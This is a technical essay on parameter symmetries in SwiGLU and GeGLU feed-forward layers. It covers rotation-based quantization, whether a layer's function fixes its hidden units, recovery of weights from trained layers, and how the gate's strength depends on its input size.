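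### Rotations in model compression

Engineers who compress language models use some of these symmetries but find others too limited. Quantization stores a model's weights, and often its activations, in very few bits. Four bits give only 16 levels, and a few large coordinates can stretch the range so far that the remaining values share only a few of them. A rotation spreads a large value over many coordinates, which makes the vector easier to quantize.

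Rotating the residual stream by a matrix R adds no computation when the model runs, because one can build the rotation into the weights by replacing W_g with W_gRᵀ, W_u with W_uRᵀ and W_o with RW_o. Since (W_gRᵀ)(Rx) = W_g x, every gate pre-activation stays the same, and so does every hidden unit. RMSNorm, the usual normalisation step, divides a vector by a multiple of its length, which a rotation preserves. It also has a learned scale for each coordinate, but one can merge these scales into the next weight matrices before rotating. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) applied such a rotation throughout LLaMA-2 models.

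The input to the down projection, the hidden vector Swish(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x, is harder to rotate. Changing W_o to W_oRᵀ cancels a rotation R of that vector, but no change to W_g and W_u produces the rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore compute it while the model runs. They use a Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign, so a fast algorithm can apply it mostly with additions and subtractions. Their 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 kept 99 percent of the original's accuracy on tasks without examples in the prompt.

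An arbitrary rotation at this point would take a lot of computation. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 hidden units per layer, so a general rotation matrix would need about 206 million multiplications per token, compared with 176 million for the gate, value and down projections together. Engineers try to reduce the computation even for the Hadamard version. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives a method for Llama 3 and Qwen3 models that needs 1.4 to 2.9 times less computation than existing fast implementations.

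The distinction also affects which rotations researchers can choose freely. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that 100 random rotations of a 4-bit LLaMA-2 7B gave benchmark accuracies up to 13 points apart, so they trained the rotations. They trained those for the residual stream and for the vectors that each attention head copies between tokens, where no nonlinear step separates the rotation from its inverse. They kept a fixed Hadamard matrix before the down projection. *Activation Denoising* (2026) still follows this division, and *SliderQuant* (2026) describes the Hadamard transform before the down projection as "non-absorbable".

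*PrismQuant* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate rotation to each layer's hidden vector and moves as much of it as possible into the weights. Its reordering of the coordinates goes into both W_g and W_u, but its sign changes go only into W_u, because Swish(−z) is not −Swish(z). The rest has to run during inference, as a Hadamard transform on blocks of coordinates plus a small correction. On Llama 3.1 8B, this made text generation 2.35 percent slower than with a plain Hadamard transform.

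The same obstacle arises in sparsification, which speeds up a model by skipping small activations. *La RoSA* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) rotates the inputs of the attention and feed-forward layers so that more coordinates are small enough to skip. It leaves the hidden vector unrotated because the element-wise product prevents that vector's rotation from being merged into the gate and value projections.

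*RoShift* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) also confines its rotation to the residual stream and treats the hidden units one at a time. It subtracts the median m_i from each unit's gate output, which brings more gate outputs close to zero, and compensates by adding Σ_i m_i(u_i·x) d_i to the layer's output. Because the value branch is linear and the medians are constants, this correction is a fixed matrix, W_o diag(m) W_u, applied to x, and it requires no mixing of hidden units. With the correction and the residual-stream rotation, generation was up to 1.72 times as fast as in the uncompressed model when the method skipped half of the computation.

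These methods confirm that the hidden axes are privileged in the symmetry sense, but they show little about how much the gate function contributes to that. Song and colleagues attribute the obstacle to nonlinear operations, and the La RoSA paper attributes it to the element-wise product. The product alone is enough, so a purely bilinear layer would also need an online rotation. In these examples, Swish adds the restriction on signs in PrismQuant, whereas in a bilinear layer the sign changes could go into either W_g or W_u.

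## Does the layer's function fix its hidden units, and when does it not?

No rotation of the hidden axes can pass through the gated product for all weights. A particular layer could still compute the same function with a different set of hidden units, as the bilinear layer for x₁² + x₂² does. For most weights, this is impossible with a Swish or GELU gate.

### Which matrices commute with an activation

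The ReLU result of Godfrey and colleagues is one case of their general theorem about ungated layers. The theorem concerns invertible matrices A that have a partner B, meaning that σ(Ay) = Bσ(y) for every vector y. Any such pair gives the layer a second set of weights, as Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*:

W₂σ(W₁x) = W₂B⁻¹σ(AW₁x).

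If σ is not a straight line and is differentiable except at a few points, the theorem says that A can only reorder the coordinates and rescale each one. To see why, differentiate coordinate i of σ(Ay) = Bσ(y) with respect to y_j:

σ′(Σ_k a_ik y_k) a_ij = b_ij σ′(y_j).

Suppose row i of A had two nonzero entries, a_ij and a_ik. Then changing y_k while holding y_j fixed would change the left side but not the right, a contradiction.

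The permitted scale factors depend on the activation function. A power z^d allows any nonzero factor, while the sigmoid allows only 1. Swish and GELU are not on Godfrey and colleagues' list, but they also allow only 1, for much the same reason that rescaling a gate row can't be offset by rescaling its value row. According to *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (2024), results of this kind go back to a 1996 theorem by Wood and Shawe-Taylor that covered only finite groups of matrices.

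This theorem doesn't settle whether a layer's function fixes its hidden units, because it covers only changes that work whatever matrix comes next. For the squaring function, it excludes rotations, yet two squaring units with the same down column can rotate freely because rotation preserves x₁² + x₂². Lim and colleagues do show that a layer's function fixes its weights if only the identity commutes with σ and both weight matrices are square and invertible. Language models don't meet this condition because their layers have more hidden units than input coordinates.

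### The argument from high powers

The uniqueness argument for gated layers starts from the non-bilinear part, ½ Σ_i h(g_i·x) C_i x. Here C_i = d_i u_iᵀ is unit i's coupling, the matrix through which its value row and down column jointly enter the function, so that C_i x = (u_i·x) d_i. Near zero, h is a sum of even powers:

Swish: h(z) = z²/2 − z⁴/24 + z⁶/240 − …

GELU: h(z) ≈ 0.80z² − 0.13z⁴ + 0.020z⁶ − …

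No even power from z² upwards is missing. Multiplying by C_i x raises each degree by one, so the non-bilinear part has terms of degree 3, 5, 7 and so on. Terms of different degree grow at different rates as x gets longer, so two layers that compute the same function must agree on each degree separately. For every even power p, they must have the same value of

Σ_i (g_i·x)^p C_i x.

A layer's function leaves much less choice of hidden units when they compute high powers than when they compute squares. As the x₁² + x₂² layer shows, the squares of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can replace those of x₁ and x₂. But the fourth powers of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ add up to 2x₁⁴ + 12x₁²x₂² + 2x₂⁴, and no combination of x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ gives the x₁²x₂² term. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) states the general result, proved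 by Newman and Slater, that the r-th powers of k nonzero polynomials, none a multiple of another, are linearly independent whenever r > k(k − 2).

In a gated layer, each power is also multiplied by a linear factor C_i x, so the argument needs one more step. Suppose that terms (v·x)^p Mx from several different gate lines add up to zero, where v is the direction of a line and M is a matrix. To isolate one line, we pick a direction for each other line that is perpendicular to it but not to the chosen line, and differentiate the sum twice along that direction. The first derivative replaces the other line's Mx with a constant vector, and the second makes its term zero. If p is large enough, what remains of the chosen line's term is zero only if its M is zero. The two layers must therefore match line by line.

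Suppose a layer has m nonzero hidden units whose gate rows lie on m different lines. Another layer with the same function must have at least one unit on each line, so if it also has m units, it has exactly one on each. On a given line, let the first layer's unit have a gate row of length c and coupling C, and let the second layer's unit have a gate row of length c′ and coupling C′. Then c^p C = c′^p C′ for all large even p, so c = c′ and C = C′.

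The sign of each gate row is still undetermined, because h is even and the non-bilinear part is therefore the same for either sign. Reversing g_i reverses unit i's term in the bilinear part, ½ Σ_i (g_i·x) C_i x, so the bilinear part determines the signs unless some group of units has bilinear parts that cancel. For example, let one unit have gate row a and value row b, and another have gate row b and value row −a, with the same down column. Reversing both gate rows then has no effect on the output.

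Apart from such coincidences, the function fixes every gate row exactly, and fixes each value row u_i and its down column d_i up to a rescaling of one against the other. In idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the difference between their squared lengths, |u_i|² − |d_i|², never changes, so the initial weights, not the function, determine how the two lengths compare. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) characterises all such constants for SwiGLU layers and contrasts them with plain GELU and SiLU layers, which have no nontrivial ones.

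The theorems that guarantee unique units in a bilinear layer with 512 inputs and outputs cover at most 256 or 510 units. The argument for gated layers has no such limit, and it works even if every unit has the same down column. The proof may need very high powers, but the lowest ones are probably enough in practice. With 512 inputs and outputs, the degree-3 terms alone have about 11.5 billion coefficients, compared with 3.1 million free parameters in a bilinear layer of 2,048 units.

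Even when the function fixes the hidden units, it may fix them only weakly if the gate inputs are small. The degree-3 term depends on a gate row's length c and its coupling C only through c²C, so it can't distinguish a long row with a weak coupling from a short row with a strong one. That requires the degree-5 term, which for Swish is z²/12 times as large as the degree-3 term, or less than 0.1 percent of it at a gate input of z = 0.1.

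Ungated networks behave similarly, except in how far their function fixes the signs of the input weights. In *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023), Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues trained several wider networks to imitate a smaller one and looked for input weight vectors that recurred across them. The recurring vectors matched those of the original neurons up to sign or scale, depending on the activation. With GELU or Swish, reversing the sign of an ungated neuron's input weights changes its output only by a linear function, which other neurons can compensate for. In a gated layer, the other units would have to compensate for a bilinear function.

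### Recovering the units of trained layers

Shi and Fu tested the weight reconstruction in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* on single feed-forward layers from trained language models. They knew each layer's width and gate function, and used the stored weights only to check the result. If many sets of units computed the same function, the reconstruction would have had no information to pick out the stored set.

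In layer 2 of Llama-3.2-1B, all 8,192 reconstructed gate directions matched stored ones when compared on 256 of the layer's 2,048 input coordinates. The lowest cosine similarity was 0.99993, every sign was correct, and the lengths were off by 0.62 percent. Extending the reconstruction to 512 coordinates reproduced 81 percent of the weights exactly after rounding to the model's 16-bit storage format. Since the method discards near-duplicate directions, the match also indicates that no two of the layer's gate rows lie on the same line, as the uniqueness argument requires.

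Shi and Fu also reconstructed six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, each with 3,072 hidden units. Using 192 input coordinates, they recovered every sign correctly and the gate lengths to within 0.2 percent. With all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the 1,024 outputs, the median output error was below 0.001 percent in every layer, and 84 to 97 percent of the weights in each matrix were within one rounding step of the stored values. They reconstructed only one layer on all inputs and outputs, layer 2 of Gemma-3-1B, which is a GeGLU layer with 6,912 units. Its median output error was about 0.5 percent. Among its larger weights, roughly 60 percent were exact and 90 percent were within one rounding step.

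All of these layers ran in 64-bit arithmetic, which is much more precise than what language models normally use. The results were less complete when the layers ran at lower precision:

| Model | Gate | Arithmetic | Median output error | Lowest gate cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-v1.1-small | GELU | 32-bit | 0.31% | 0.998 |
| AMD-Llama-135M | Swish | 32-bit, with less precise multiplication (TF32) | 0.87% | 0.26 |
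| Kshana-170M | Swish | 16-bit (FP16) | 0.87% | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Swish | 16-bit (BF16) | 4.6% | 0.05 |

The median cosine was above 0.9999 in all four cases, so most gate rows were right. But in two cases, at least one reconstructed row was almost perpendicular to its stored counterpart. The Kshana result shows that a layer's median output error can be under 1 percent even when some of its units are wrong. The models also differ in width and activation, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of precision. In a closer comparison, Shi and Fu ran one Qwen layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded only its outputs. The median error was 0.8 percent with 32-bit outputs and 1.9 or 8.0 percent with 16-bit outputs, depending on the format.

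The more important limitation is that the inputs were random vectors, not activations from text, and many were large. For the high-precision SwiGLU layers, the standard deviation of a coordinate ranged from 0.04 to 30. The method can recover little more than c²C for each unit from small inputs, so it needs large ones to separate a gate row's length from its coupling. But a language model's normalisation step gives all input vectors about the same length before the learned scales apply. So *Cryptanalytic Extraction* is good evidence that the full functions of these layers fix their units, but it doesn't show that their outputs on ordinary text would. Each target also had only one run.

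### Opposite gate rows

The uniqueness argument requires gate rows on different lines, and g and −g lie on the same one. If two units have these gate rows and the couplings C and −C, they add up to

σ(g·x) Cx − σ(−g·x) Cx = (g·x) Cx,

because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z for both Swish and GELU. The pair is exactly bilinear, however large the input.

The earlier SwiGLU unit, with gate row (−2, 2) and value row (1, 1), had an activation of 5.28 at x = (1, 2). At the same input, a partner with gate row (2, −2), value row (−1, −1) and the same down column has pre-activation −2 and value −3, so its activation is 0.72. The two activations sum to 6, which is the activation of the bilinear unit.

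A SwiGLU or GeGLU layer with 2m hidden units can compute any function that a bilinear layer with m units can, with all of the bilinear layer's freedom to use different hidden units for the same function. For example, four units with gate rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can compute x₁² + x₂² exactly, and so can four units with gate rows along the diagonals. Each pair of units with opposite gate rows also computes the same function if the gate rows are scaled up and the value rows scaled down by the same factor, or if the gate and value rows swap roles. A single Swish or GELU unit allows neither change.

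In an ungated layer, the same identity makes a pair of neurons linear. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue such pairs and other redundant groups of neurons. They compare networks by how similar the hidden vectors for different inputs are within each network. By this measure, networks with more neurons than their function requires can compute exactly the same function but have almost uncorrelated hidden representations. The more spare neurons a layer has, the more its hidden representations can vary without changing the function.

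### Identical gate rows

If two units have the same gate row g, their joint output is

σ(g·x)(C₁ + C₂)x,

so the function fixes only the sum of their couplings. With value rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and down columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is the identity matrix, and the two units together output σ(g·x)x. Rotating the value rows and down columns by the same angle leaves the sum unchanged. More generally, one can multiply the pair of value rows by any invertible 2 × 2 matrix if one applies the inverse to the down columns. If all the units in a layer had the same gate row, the layer would compute σ(g·x)W_oW_u x, and its hidden axes would be as arbitrary as those of a layer with no activation function at all.

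Only the values can mix, so the gate row stays fixed. Two units with the same gate row can still compute different values and write them in different output directions, so they are less redundant than two neurons with the same input weights in an ungated layer. Those neurons always have the same activation, so one could replace both.

Training can produce such duplicates, at least in small networks. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained ungated networks of up to five neurons, with two inputs, one output and no biases. Between 10 and 30 percent of runs ended with at least two neurons that had the same input weights. This almost never happened in networks with biases. SwiGLU layers usually have no biases either, but they have thousands of inputs and outputs, so these frequencies are weak evidence about them.

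### Short gate rows

The third exception is a limit. Multiply a unit's gate row by a small number ε and its value row by 2/ε. If the pre-activation was z and the value b, the Swish unit's new activation is

Swish(εz)·2b/ε = zb(1 + tanh(εz/2)),

which approaches the bilinear product zb as ε approaches zero. If both units of the x₁² + x₂² pair have this form, the output at x = (1, 0) is 1 + tanh(ε/2), while the pair rotated by 45 degrees gives exactly 1. The gap falls to 0.5 percent at ε = 0.01, where the value rows have length 200. (The down columns could take up some of this length instead.)

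For every ε above zero, the function still fixes the units, but the difference between the alternatives shrinks toward zero as ε does. Ungated networks have similar limits. According to *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018), for some functions no network of a given size is the best approximation, and networks whose error approaches the lower bound must have weights that grow without bound.

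Gradient descent can move towards such a limit. Martinelli and colleagues found runs in which the input weights of two ungated neurons converged while their output weights grew in opposite directions. Together, the two neurons approached a gated linear unit, which no two such neurons with finite weights can compute exactly. This finding doesn't establish whether SwiGLU layers drift towards bilinear units in the same way. Measuring the length of the gate rows isn't enough to tell, because a short gate row can still produce a large pre-activation if the input is large enough.

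The first two exceptions depend on the weights alone, and exact cases appear to be rare. In the Llama layer, all 8,192 gate lines are different. For Qwen3-0.6B, *Cryptanalytic Extraction* linked any two units whose gate rows had a cosine above 0.45 in absolute value, which covers both similar and opposite rows. Most of the resulting groups had a single unit, but the largest had about 100. Units in the large groups may be able to mix approximately. The architecture therefore allows a layer's function to fix its hidden units but doesn't guarantee it. How firmly the function fixes them in a trained layer depends on the layer's weights and on the gate inputs that text produces.

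## Does the value projection stay free of a basis?

Swish and GELU act on g_i·x, not on u_i·x. In an ordinary network, a matrix with no activation function after it has arbitrary output axes, so one might expect only the gate projection, and not the value projection W_u, to get a privileged basis.

### The layer with its gates held constant

Write s_i = σ(g_i·x) for the gate output of unit i, and diag(s) for the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The layer's output is

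f(x) = W_o diag(s) W_u x.

If the gate outputs s were the same for every input, W_o, diag(s) and W_u would multiply into a single fixed matrix with no hidden axes. For any invertible matrix A, we could replace diag(s)W_u with A diag(s)W_u and W_o with W_oA⁻¹ without changing the product. In Llama 3 8B, the value and down projections of one layer hold about 117 million weights, while the product has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 17 million.

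Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this collapse to whole models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Golden treated the gate outputs, attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants and obtained one matrix for each input token. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's final vector to about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. So at any single input, the value projection has no privileged basis. But the matrices are accurate only at the input for which Golden computed them.

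In attention, the value path can stay free of a basis even though the attention weights change with the input. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix, takes a weighted sum over tokens, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Each attention weight multiplies all of the head's coordinates equally, so mixing those coordinates before or after the weighted sum gives the same result. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore merges an arbitrary invertible matrix into a head's value weights and its inverse into the output weights. In the gated layer, it can merge only a separate factor for each hidden unit. Chen and colleagues likewise build their rotation of the attention values into the weights, but not all of their rotation of the hidden vector.

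The value projections in attention and in gated layers are both linear, so linearity can't explain why only attention values lack a privileged basis. The difference is that attention multiplies a head's whole value vector by the same weight, whereas a gated layer multiplies each hidden unit by its own gate value.

### Gates that change with the input

To see which mixtures are possible, replace W_u with AW_u and W_o with W_oA⁻¹, and leave the gate projection alone. The output becomes W_oA⁻¹ diag(s) AW_u x. For this to equal the original output whatever W_u and W_o are, A must commute with diag(s), which means

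(s_i − s_j) A_ij = 0 for every pair of units i and j.

If the gates of units i and j differ on even one input, A_ij must be zero. If this is true of every pair, A is diagonal, and we can only rescale each value row separately. The value projection therefore gets its hidden axes from the gates, although no nonlinearity acts on it directly.

This argument applies to changes that work for all weights. For a particular layer, by the uniqueness argument, the function determines each coupling C_i = d_i u_iᵀ separately, apart from exceptions such as equal gate rows. Every row of C_i is a multiple of u_iᵀ and every column is a multiple of d_i, so the only freedom left for each unit is to multiply u_i by a nonzero factor, possibly negative, and divide d_i by the same factor.

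Very few gate settings can be enough to fix the axes. Suppose we could hold the gates at s, measure the matrix M = W_o diag(s) W_u, and then do the same with the gates at s′ to get M′. If W_o and W_u are square and invertible,

M′M⁻¹ = W_o diag(s′_i/s_i) W_o⁻¹.

The down columns are eigenvectors of this matrix, with eigenvalues s′_i/s_i. If these ratios all differ, the two settings determine the down columns up to scale, and the value rows follow. With one setting, we would learn nothing about either. Llama 3 8B has 3.5 times as many hidden units as stream coordinates, so its matrices aren't square, and counting weights shows that we would need at least seven settings. In a real layer, we also can't hold the gates fixed while varying the values, because both depend on the same x, so we had to separate the units by their powers in the uniqueness argument.

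Together with reordering, the remaining freedom gives the layer's general symmetry group. For any reordering matrix P and any diagonal matrix D with nonzero entries, the changes

W_g → PW_g, W_u → DPW_u, W_o → W_oPᵀD⁻¹

leave the output the same. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* proves this and singles out the case in which every entry of D is 1 or −1. Those are the only members of the group that preserve the length of every hidden vector. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) includes the same rescaling among the symmetries it considers for merging models.

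The group also affects how to train the value projection. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* recommends the same kind of update for W_u as for W_g. If we reorder the hidden units or rotate the residual stream, the update should change in the same way, but it need not rotate with the hidden axes. Ordinary attention projections get updates that rotate with both the input and output axes.

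The blog post *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, by guydar, reaches a similar view by writing Swish as z·sigmoid(z). Each unit is then a bilinear product, (g_i·x)(u_i·x), multiplied by a sigmoid that varies with the input, and the post describes these sigmoids as inducing an additional privileged basis. The author warns that none of the post's claims have been tested. The algebra supports the claim about the basis in the uniqueness sense, but experiments are needed to show whether trained features follow the resulting axes.

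### Mixing two value rows

Consider two units whose down columns are perpendicular and have length 1. If their values are v₁ and v₂, they contribute s₁v₁ along the first column and s₂v₂ along the second. Now rotate the pair of value rows by an angle θ, and the pair of down columns by the same angle. The contribution changes by a vector of length

|sin θ| · |s₁ − s₂| · √(v₁² + v₂²).

The change is zero whenever the two gates agree, and it grows in proportion to the difference between them.

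For a numerical example, let the value rows be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the down columns be the same two vectors. A 45-degree turn makes both the value rows and the down columns (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. With Swish gates and the input x = (2, 1), the outputs are:

| Gate rows | Gate outputs | Original output | Output after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1.76 and 1.76 | (3.52, 1.76) | (3.52, 1.76) |
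| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.76 and 0.73 | (3.52, 0.73) | (3.01, 2.28) |

With different gate rows, the output moves by 1.63, or 45 percent of its original length. At x = (1, 1), the same two gates happen to have equal values, so mixing has no effect.

Gates in a trained layer may be correlated without being equal. If two gate outputs have the same mean and the same variance τ², and their correlation is ρ, the average of (s₁ − s₂)² is 2τ²(1 − ρ). The typical change is therefore proportional to √(1 − ρ).

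To put numbers on this, assume that each gate pre-activation follows a standard normal distribution and that the values are independent of the gates. The Swish outputs then have a variance of 0.31 and a mean square of 0.36. A 45-degree turn changes the pair's contribution by about √(0.88(1 − ρ)) of its typical (root-mean-square) size:

| Correlation of the gate outputs | Typical change from a 45-degree turn |
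|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 3% |

Mixing the value rows of two units changes their contribution substantially even when their gate outputs have a correlation of 0.9, so the rows are nearly interchangeable only if the gates are almost duplicates. In the weight-recovery experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, many units had no other gate row with a cosine above 0.45 in absolute value. If inputs were spread evenly over all directions, the gate outputs of such a unit and any other would have a correlation of at most about 0.4, and mixing their value rows would change their contribution by roughly 70 percent or more. Real activations are not spread evenly, so the actual correlations may be higher.

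The estimate also assumes that the gates have the same average size. If one gate's output is always three times the other's, the correlation is 1 but the gates differ. We can then move the factor of 3 into the value row of the unit with the larger gate, so that the two units have equal gates and mix freely. Free mixing therefore requires only that the gates stay in a constant ratio.

### The constant part of the gate in RoShift

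Real gates lie between the two extremes, since part of each gate output is constant and part varies. RoShift's median correction separates the two. Song and colleagues could fix each unit's median gate output m_i in advance because it varies little from one calibration sample to another. In full, the layer is

f(x) = W_o diag(m) W_u x + Σ_i (s_i − m_i)(u_i·x) d_i.

The first term's matrix, which RoShift precomputes, has no hidden axes, while the second term still depends on the individual units.

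RoShift skips the units whose gate outputs are closest to their medians, which amounts to setting those gate outputs to m_i. Without the shift, the method skips the units whose gate outputs are closest to zero and so sets them to zero. On Llama 3.1 8B, Song and colleagues compared the two versions without their residual-stream rotation. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, on which the full model scores 63.9:

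| Share of computation skipped | Gates set to zero | Gates set to their medians |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| 50% | 53.0 | 59.0 |
| 60% | 42.6 | 53.3 |

The constant part of the gate evidently contributes a good deal to the layer's computation. At the 50 percent setting, around half of the units at a given token act only through the precomputed matrix, where their individual axes make no difference. The loss of about five points isn't due to the constant gates alone, because the method also skips computation in the attention layers and the gate projection.

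This doesn't make the value projection free of a basis, because RoShift selects individual units, and different ones for different tokens. A gate output can also vary widely from token to token while its median stays the same across samples of text. This variation distinguishes the units, and RoShift keeps the largest deviations.

### What one can read from a value row

The SwiGLU unit from the first example has value row (1, 1) and down column (0.5, −1). At x = (1, 2), its activation is 5.28 and it adds (2.64, −5.28) to the output. If we keep the gate row but change the value row to (−10, −10) and the down column to (−0.05, 0.1), the activation becomes −52.8, but the unit's contribution to the output stays the same for this and every other input.

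An interpreter can therefore read the line along which a value row lies, but not its length or sign. For example, knowing that a value row lies along a direction that represents French text isn't enough to determine whether the unit writes its down column or the negative of it when the text is French and the gate is open. That depends on the signs of u_i and d_i together. Likewise, the sign of the cosine between a unit's gate and value rows isn't meaningful on its own, since reversing both u_i and d_i flips it. Between two value rows, only the absolute value of the cosine is meaningful.

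The hidden activation has the same ambiguity. One can compare a unit's activations across inputs, but a comparison of two units' raw activations depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying each activation's absolute value by the length of the unit's down column removes this dependence, because the product is the length of the vector that the unit adds to the output. Similarly, the product |u_i||d_i| measures the strength of a unit's coupling, which neither length does alone.

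Methods that rank hidden units by the size of their gradients have the same problem. When a value row gets longer, its gradient shrinks and the gradient for its down column grows. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that if the gradients are nonzero, rescaling can put the units in any order without changing the model's function. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter SwiGLU model, the top-ranked units before and after one such rescaling had a median overlap of 35 percent. Multiplying the length of each weight vector by the length of its gradient gives a score that rescaling doesn't change.

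*D²Quant* (2026) uses the arbitrary scale to compress models, picking a factor for each hidden unit that makes the down projection easier to store in few bits. This need not make the value projection harder to store, because each value row has its own scale in the compressed format, which can absorb the factor. A value row's length in a trained model also depends partly on the optimizer. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, describes how weights drift under Adam in ways that, like this rescaling, don't affect the function.

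A gate row has more to read than a value row, because the freedom to change length and sign belongs only to the value row and the down column:

| Property | Gate row g_i | Value row u_i |
|---|---|---|
| Line along which it lies | fixed | fixed |
| Length | fixed; affects how closely the gate resembles a ReLU | free; only the product with the length of d_i is fixed |
| Sign | fixed, apart from coincidences; determines which inputs open the gate | free; only the sign relative to d_i is fixed |

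Even the fixed directions refer to the layer's input after normalisation. Doubling one of the learned normalisation scales and halving the matching columns of W_g and W_u leaves the model's output unchanged. An interpreter should therefore multiply each entry of a gate or value row by the matching scale before comparing the row with directions in the residual stream.

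## How does the effect of the gate grow with the size of its input?

*Expanded Gating Ranges Improve Activation Functions* (2024) writes the activation of a SwiGLU or GeGLU unit as a product zb times a factor between 0 and 1, where z is the gate's input and b is the unit's value u·x. The factor is sigmoid(z) for Swish and Φ(z) for GELU, and both equal ½ at z = 0. If the factor were ½ for every z, the unit would be bilinear, with activation zb/2. The gate's effect therefore depends on how far the factor moves from ½.

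Twice that distance is the size of the unit's non-bilinear part relative to its bilinear part. In the earlier notation it is |h(z)/z|, which equals

tanh(|z|/2) for Swish and erf(|z|/√2) for GELU.

| Size of the gate input, \|z\| | Swish | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

This ratio is the gate's strength. When |z| = a, it also equals the relative gap between the original and rotated pairs in the two-unit example at x = (a, 0).

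We can also read the Swish column by comparing a unit's activations at x and −x. The activation with the smaller magnitude is e^(−|z|) times the other, which is 90 percent at |z| = 0.1, 37 percent at 1 and 2 percent at 4. In a bilinear unit, the two are always equal.

GELU is stronger because its switch moves faster. Near zero, the sigmoid has slope 0.25 and Φ has slope 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Doubling these gives strengths of about 0.5|z| and 0.80|z|, so GELU acts about 1.6 times as strongly as Swish on small inputs. At |z| = 2 the advantage is down to 1.25 times, and it almost disappears by 4. The Gemma layer in *Cryptanalytic Extraction* uses an approximation from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, which replaces Φ(z) with

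½(1 + tanh[√(2/π)(z + 0.044715z³)]).

Its slope at zero is the same, so the factor of 1.6 applies to Gemma too.

### Averages over many inputs

The gate input z varies from token to token, so we compare the mean squares of the two parts, h(z)b/2 and zb/2. Suppose that z is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, and that b is independent of z. When we divide the first mean square by the second, the factor for b cancels and leaves E[h(z)²]/E[z²], where E stands for the average.

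For small z, h(z) is about z²/2 with Swish and √(2/π)z² with GELU. A normal variable has E[z²] = s² and E[z⁴] = 3s⁴, so

Swish: (¼ · 3s⁴)/s² = 0.75s²,

GELU: ((2/π) · 3s⁴)/s² ≈ 1.9s².

At s = 0.2 the formulas give 3.0 percent for Swish and 7.6 percent for GELU. These are ratios of squared sizes, so the ratios of typical sizes are their square roots, 17 and 28 percent. Both are higher than the strengths at |z| = 0.2, which are 10 and 16 percent, because inputs far from zero contribute more to both parts.

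For GELU, an exact formula follows from a result of Tsuchida, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points*, who worked out the average of GELU(z)² over normally distributed inputs. Since z and h(z) are uncorrelated here, E[GELU(z)²] is a quarter of E[z²] + E[h(z)²]. Solving for the ratio gives

4s²/(π(1 + s²)√(1 + 2s²)) + (2/π)·arcsin(s²/(1 + s²)).

The table uses this formula for GELU and numerical averages for Swish.

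| Standard deviation s | Swish, ratio of squared sizes | GELU, ratio of squared sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 34% |
| 1 | 42% | 70% |
| 2 | 76% | 93% |

The small-input formulas work well at s = 0.2 but fail at s = 1, where the GELU formula gives 190 percent. The true ratio can't exceed 100 percent, because |h(z)| never exceeds |z|.

Gate inputs in real models may not be normally distributed. Without that assumption, the small-input result for Swish is E[z⁴]/(4E[z²]), so at a given s, a distribution with heavier tails gives a higher ratio. A small share of large inputs can also account for much of the output. In two small SwiGLU models trained for *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2.7 and 5.0 percent of gate inputs were above 0.88, but they accounted for about half of the summed squares of the hidden activations.

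The assumption that values are independent of gates is also doubtful. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that the absolute cosine between gate and value rows rose steadily during training. In the extreme case where b is a multiple of z, the average becomes E[z⁶]/(4E[z⁴]) = 1.25s² for Swish and 3.2s² for GELU. Alignment can therefore raise the small-input averages by up to two thirds.

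These figures describe single units. The non-bilinear parts of different units in a layer can cancel even when each is large, as they do when two units have opposite gate rows and opposite couplings.

### Gate inputs that stay away from zero

The strength measure suggests that a unit is nearly bilinear only if its gate inputs are near zero. That isn't quite right. Suppose a unit's gate inputs all lie close to some number m. (This can happen without biases if the layer's input vectors have a large component in common.) Near m, the gate function is approximately

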